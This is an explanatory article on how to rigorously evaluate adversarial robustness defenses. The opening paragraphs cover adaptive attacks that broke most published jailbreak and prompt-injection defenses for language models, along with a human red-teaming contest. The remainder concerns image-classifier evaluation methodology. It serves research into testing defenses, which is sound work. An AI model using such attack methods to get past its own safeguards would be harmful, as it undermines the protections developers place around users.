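Defenses for language models mostly address prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce content its developers want it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such defenses. Some change the model's instructions or training, some filter its inputs and outputs, and others rely on information hidden from the attacker. The original evaluations of most of these defenses found attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

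The original tests had two common weaknesses. Many reused a fixed list of prompts that had worked on earlier models. A defense can block such a list without stopping new prompts, especially if its designers trained it on similar examples. Other tests ran a general-purpose attack program with little computing time and didn't adjust it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider such testing worse than the testing of image classifiers ten years earlier. They argue that a tester should try as hard as possible to break a defense, and that even a failed attempt doesn't prove the defense robust.

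When Nasr and colleagues ran the same automated attack on one of the twelve defenses with and without knowledge of it, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge and 76% with none. Since 76% is already high, much of the original overestimate of robustness came from weak attacks, as with JPEG on web pages. The twelve tests used different benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues don't rank the defenses by the results. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

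An attacker who fully knows an image defense would naturally backpropagate through it, but this works much less well for text. A pixel value can change by 1/255, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small change fairly well. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attacker can't change a token slightly. The attacker can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but following it usually doesn't lead to another real token. The nearest real token may be far away, and replacing one word can change the model's behavior abruptly.

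Graph edges are also discrete, but each has only two states, and a graph network can process an edge with a fractional weight. A token may have 100,000 alternatives, so a sequence of 20 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible versions. One well-known gradient-based method takes 500 steps to optimize 20 tokens and tests 512 candidates at each step. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly. Such a search can still account for the defense by testing each candidate on the complete defended system, much as the brute-force attack on graphs does.

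The weakness of these attacks makes failed tests harder to interpret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that one of the 2018 warning signs, an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget, doesn't carry over to language models. Even with no limit on the text, automated attacks often failed against undefended models, so the same failure against a defended model doesn't show that the defense is hiding its gradients. AI agents have since devised better attack algorithms, but a tester still needs to run the attack on the undefended model first, because if it fails there too, its failure against the defense is no evidence of robustness.

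Human attackers remain useful for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defenses, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but testing with the program alone would have made some of these defenses look safe.

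## How a results table can show the difference

Most of the inflated figures so far came from tests that used only one kind of attack, or several attacks that failed for the same reason. Readers could have caught many of them if the papers had included a table with the right attacks side by side and stated how the testers ran each one. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues give a checklist that covers most of what such a table needs. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defense could satisfy every item, while Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, does not. They also advise against a huge table of similar attacks that nobody has adapted to the defense. A short table with different kinds of attack, each carefully tuned, is more useful.

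### Six rows and three models

Suppose someone has built a purifier and tests it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. All the accuracies in this table are invented.

| Attack | Gradient | Settings | Undefended | Purifier | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| Oblivious | Through the bare classifier | 8/255, 200 steps, 5 restarts, 1 draw | 0% | 85% | 86% |
| Transfer | Through a separately trained copy of the classifier | 8/255, 200 steps, 5 restarts, 1 draw | 14% | 78% | 80% |
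| Black-box | None, uses only the outputs | 8/255, 5,000 queries, 1 restart, new draw per query | 1% | 66% | 61% |
| Adaptive | Exact, through the purifier and the classifier | 8/255, 200 steps, 5 restarts, 20 draws | 0% | 42% | 56% |
| Worst result per input | – | All of the above | 0% | 39% | 55% |

In the oblivious and transfer rows, the tester computes one set of images and tries it on all three models. In the black-box and adaptive rows, the tester attacks each model directly. A paper that printed only the first two rows could report that the purifier raises robust accuracy from 0% to 85%. In the last row, the purifier's robust accuracy is 39%, 16 points below adversarial training.

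Readers can use the undefended model's results to check whether the attacks work, and the adversarially trained network's results to compare the new defense with an existing alternative. For any earlier defense in the table, the guidelines recommend listing the lowest accuracy anyone has measured. If its inventors claimed 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the table should list 80%.

### What the rows can reveal

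The no-attack row shows how much the defense degrades performance in ordinary use. For a detector, it should include the false-alarm rate, preferably as a curve that shows how clean accuracy falls as the detector rejects more images.

Low accuracy in the oblivious row is enough to refute a defense, but high accuracy there is very weak evidence that the defense works. The row is still worth including because, if the oblivious and adaptive searches are equally thorough, the gap between the two accuracies shows how much of the apparent robustness depends on the attacker not knowing about the defense.

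Transfer and black-box attacks don't need the defended model's gradients, so they can succeed when a defense hides them. For the transfer row, Carlini and colleagues recommend generating adversarial images on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, and choosing images which that model misclassifies with high confidence. An adversarially trained network is also a good source of images. For the black-box row, they suggest including at least one attack that sees only the predicted label, because a defense has fewer ways to interfere with it by accident. Randomized defenses often stop black-box attacks for reasons unrelated to robustness, so a high figure in that row is weaker evidence for such defenses.

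The adaptive row has to include how the tester obtained the gradient. The label "white-box PGD" isn't enough, because DiffPure's measured accuracy was 81% with gradients from BPDA, 74% with the adjoint method and 47% with a surrogate.

### Orderings that point to a faulty attack

In each column, accuracy in the adaptive row should be at least as low as in the other attack rows, since the adaptive attacker knows the most. If accuracy is lower in the transfer or black-box row, the defense is probably masking its gradients. If it is lower in the oblivious row, the tester has adapted the attack badly. The guidelines recommend making the same comparison for individual images and looking for a pattern in those where only the weaker attack succeeded.

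Random noise should be the weakest attack, and the guidelines suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. For randomized defenses, they also suggest fixing the random draw and attacking again. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness stopped it, and the tester should look for a bug. The five warning signs from 2018 cover similar comparisons between different settings of one attack.

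A weaker attack can outperform a stronger one even when gradients aren't masked. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels them. Ten steps of PGD lowered its accuracy score by 92.0%, but 100 steps of a stronger attack lowered it by only 89.4%. They argue that the gradients were informative, partly because transfer attacks had almost no effect. The loss probably explains this ordering, because it rewarded removing boxes rather than directly lowering the accuracy score. The stronger attack removed 89.0% of the boxes, while PGD removed 29.0%. The accuracy scores were also close, at 0.042 after PGD and 0.056 after the stronger attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference of 0.014 is smaller than the variation between runs on unmodified images, which was up to 0.03.

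### The worst result for each image

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same ten images. Attack A succeeds on images 1 to 4, and attack B succeeds on images 5 to 8.

| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 5 to 8 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. An attacker who tries both and keeps whichever works will break eight of the ten images, so the defense has at most 20% robust accuracy. In general, let $c_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x_i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

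$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_a(x_i)}_{\text{worst result per input}}\ \le\ \underbrace{\min_a\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(x_i)}_{\text{best single attack}}.$$

If attack B had also broken images 1 to 4, the combined figure would have stayed at 60%. Two results of 60% can therefore give a combined figure anywhere from 20% to 60%, so a reader can't work it out from the averages. The paper has to compute it from the results for each image, as AutoAttack does.

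Carlini and colleagues say the combined figure is often close to that of the best single attack. They still recommend it because it also prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one defense does better against attack X and another against attack Y.

If a defense is randomized, the tester should first pick the most damaging version of each image, then score it on fresh random draws. Otherwise, running more attacks could lower the measured accuracy just by chance.

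### Budget curves and convergence

A table gives accuracy at one perturbation budget, while a curve shows it over a range. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and should fall to zero. Two of the 2018 warning signs are easy to see because they make the curve level off above zero or stop falling as the budget grows. Some points on a curve are impossible for any defense. On MNIST, for example, the median Euclidean distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is under 9, so no defense can truthfully claim a larger median distance to an adversarial example.

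An attack that looks for the smallest successful change to each image produces the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size in one run. Suppose the smallest changes for ten images, in units of 1/255, are 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 30, where 0 means the model misclassified the unchanged image. Seven of the ten values exceed 4, so accuracy at 4/255 is 70%. At 8/255 it is 50%, and at 16/255 it is 20%.

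PGD needs a separate run for each budget. An image broken at a small budget is also broken at every larger one, so a tester can save time by not attacking it again. But accuracy can then never rise as the budget grows, and such a rise is one symptom of a faulty attack, so the raw results from separate full runs are more useful for finding faults.

To check convergence, the tester doubles the number of steps. If 200 steps leave 42% accuracy and 400 leave 41.8%, 200 were probably enough. If 400 leave 35%, the search was still making progress at 200. The same check works for restarts and random draws. According to the guidelines, white-box attacks at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet should need from under 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks at that budget may need more than 100,000 queries. The guidelines also state that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker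 could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Error bars for small samples

Strong attacks are slow, so many papers use only a few hundred images. If $p$ is the measured accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy near 50%, this is plus or minus 9.8 percentage points with 100 images, 4.3 with 512 and 1.0 with 10,000. The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 100 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although the accuracy on other images could still be as high as about 3%.

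Many papers instead report the standard deviation over several runs on the same images. This measures the variation from the random draws, which can be far smaller than the error from the choice of images.

When two defenses are attacked on the same images, only the images on which one succeeds and the other fails help show which is more robust. Suppose that out of 512 images, only defense A classifies 30 correctly under attack, and only defense B classifies another 27 correctly. A leads by three images, but the standard error of that lead is about $\sqrt{30+27} \approx 7.5$ images, so the lead is too small to show that A is more robust.

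### Saving the images

A bug let the first attack by Zhang's team on Ensemble Everything Everywhere exceed the budget. The team then saved the altered images and scored them with a separate script. Every tester should do the same and publish the saved images. The script should also check that no pixel value has changed by more than the budget or left the valid range.

An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the original values and the budget are also whole numbers, rounding can't push a pixel over the limit, but it can make a barely successful attack fail, so the script should score the saved files. Anyone can later score the same files with new random draws, or combine them with images from another attack to lower the worst result for each input.

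### A test for the attack itself

To find out whether a failed attack missed something, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists. They compare the method to a unit test in software, which checks one component on a case with a known answer. For each test image, it works like this:

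1. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
2. Draw 999 random points around the image, well within the perturbation budget, and usually one more point at the very edge of it.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that the image and the 999 inner points belong to one class and the edge point to the other.
4. If the new layer separates them perfectly, run the original attack on the altered network. Otherwise, skip the image.

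The edge point is within the budget and has a different label from the image, so it is an adversarial example. If the attack finds no adversarial example, the attack is at fault. The new layer's outputs cover the same range as the original's, because unusually large or small logits can make an attack fail by themselves.

For example, suppose the defense that rounds its input to one decimal receives 0.58, and the attack has a budget of 0.06, which allows anything from 0.52 to 0.64. The inner points, between 0.56 and 0.60, all round to 0.6, and the edge point, 0.52, rounds to 0.5. The new last layer puts its threshold at 0.55. PGD with the exact gradient stays at 0.58 and fails the test. BPDA with steps of 0.02 moves to 0.56 and then to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5, so the attack passes.

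In this example, a quarter of random guesses would also pass, so the test is too easy to be informative. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare each attack with random guessing. They start with the hardest version of the test and make it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random guessing does nearly as well at that point, the attack does not pass.

A detector needs two versions of the test. In the normal version, the planted example gets past the detector. But the altered task may be so unfamiliar that the detector rarely rejects anything, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects.

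They applied the test to thirteen published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and requiring a success rate of 95%. The original attacks on eleven of them failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. The remaining two looked strong, and in both cases the failed test led to a better attack:

- A defense by Sarkar and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Some layers rescale their values using averages over many images, and the code let those averages change during the attack. With the averages fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed every time and lowered robust accuracy to 1% or less.
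- For a detector called ML-LOO, the original attack had ignored the detector. It scored 26% on the normal test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack that also copied the features of an ordinary image scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to under 12%.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong, as the other two defenses show. The original attack on EMPIR passed with a perfect score, but the evaluation used it incorrectly. It pushed images away from the predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. This bug had no effect in the test because the altered network always classifies the original image correctly. For the other defense, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder. A planted example may also be easier to find than a natural one. A defense with an unusual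 last layer needs its own version of the test.

If an attack fails the test, its failures are poor evidence of robustness, but failing the test doesn't prove that the defense is weak either. The attack's successes still count, and four of the later attacks that broke these defenses also failed the test.

### Three recent papers

The SSNI method from the web-page tests comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. It estimates how far each image is from ordinary images and chooses the amount of purification noise accordingly. Their reporting is good because they attack each purifier with and without SSNI under the same settings, and recompute the noise level at every attack step. They also state the number of steps, draws, images and runs, and explain that the gradients come from a surrogate.

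*NADD*, a purifier from 2026 that uses much more noise than DiffPure, takes few enough steps that an attack can compute exact gradients through it. The paper also lists adversarially trained networks beside the purifiers, which few purification papers do. The table combines results from both papers for classifiers of the same size on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The adversarially trained network is the strongest of that size in the *NADD* comparison.

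| Defense | No attack | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure with SSNI | 93.29% | 82.10% | 66.94% | 48.63% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 85.24% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | – | 63.38% | 66.01% |

Under AutoAttack, NADD leads adversarial training by 7.7 points. Comparing the lowest figure in each row instead puts adversarial training ahead by 3.9 points, and by 6.1 on a larger network. The 3.9-point lead is within the sampling error of 512 images. The *NADD* paper acknowledges that NADD trails adversarial training under PGD, and fairly notes that the adversarially trained networks trained specifically against this kind of change.

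Its headline result, a record 44.23% on ImageNet, was measured under AutoAttack. Both purifiers in the table had much higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a PGD result should be reported alongside the record. The paper conjectures that the extra noise helps by deceiving white-box attacks. If so, an attack with more than 20 draws per step might remove part of the gain.

SSNI mainly improves clean accuracy, which rises from 89.71% to 93.29% for DiffPure. Robust accuracy under PGD rises from 47.98% to 48.63%, or about three images out of 512. The lowest robust accuracy across the five attacks Sun and colleagues tried was 48.15%. They don't combine the attacks image by image in their main tables. An exact gradient would probably lower the figure further, as it did by about 8 points for plain DiffPure in 2026 tests by Du and colleagues.

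In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) defend a service that returns class probabilities. Their method slightly alters the probabilities to mislead attackers who estimate gradients from them. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of Square Attack under an ℓ∞ budget from 99.38% on an undefended model to 30.71%.

The method never changes the predicted label, so every adversarial example for the undefended network also works on the defended one, and a table row for transfer attacks would be the same for both. The defense only makes adversarial examples harder to find. That is a legitimate aim against an attacker limited to 1,000 queries, as in these tests, but the results are weak evidence of how well the defense would hold up against an attacker who can make 100,000.

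The paper also compares the defense with two others, AAA and RLS, under two adaptive attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. A column labeled "max" lists the higher of the two success rates. An attacker who tries both attacks on every image will have a success rate between that number and the sum of the two rates.

| Defense | Averaging attack | Pendulum attack | Listed maximum | Possible range with both |
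|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% | 40.53% to 62.47% |
| RLS | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% | 36.19% to 59.74% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% | 30.12% to 54.16% |

The ranges overlap, so these figures don't establish which defense is best. Javeri and colleagues could settle this without running another attack, by counting the images on which at least one attack succeeded. Their ordinary Square Attack had succeeded 33.83% of the time against gradient confusion on the same network, under an ℓ∞ budget. If the adaptive attacks used that budget too, adapting the attack made it weaker, which suggests the adaptation was poor.

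### Computing time and conflicts of interest

A full table can require a lot of computing. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image for an exact-gradient attack on DiffPure, and at that rate one run on 500 images takes 150 hours. Finding the worst result per input can take less time, because an attack can skip the images that an earlier one broke. If a surrogate attack takes 4 minutes per image and breaks half of them, the exact attack only has to run on the other 250, and the total falls to about 108 hours. The rows are then harder to compare, since the slower attack no longer covers every image. To compare the attacks directly, the tester can run all of them on a random subset of 100 images.

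When computing time is short, testing fewer images is better than using a weaker attack. A strong attack on 100 images gives a figure with an error of about 10 points in either direction, which the paper can report, while a weak attack on 10,000 images gives a precise figure that may be 40 points too high without the reader knowing. The unit test also takes computing time. Zimmermann and colleagues used about 2,500 GPU hours for all their experiments, or roughly 190 per defense.

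Researchers also have little incentive to defeat their own defense, because a successful attack may leave them with nothing to publish. Carlini and colleagues ask that once researchers finish a defense, they change their mindset and try as hard as they can to break it. They quote Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool." Most of the inventors of the defenses in the 2020 study had tried adaptive attacks, but their evaluations still fell short.

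A reviewer who finds a failed unit test or an impossible ordering in the table can reject the evidence for a defense without designing a new attack. Critics have usually had to break the defense instead. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. Mathematicians can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false.

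Other researchers can also attack a defense if its inventors make that easy. The 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them. Under the guidelines, inventors should therefore release the trained model, the code and a one-line command that classifies an image with the full defense. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted only about one paper that retested old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. AI agents like those tested on AutoAdvExBench could help researchers retest more defenses.
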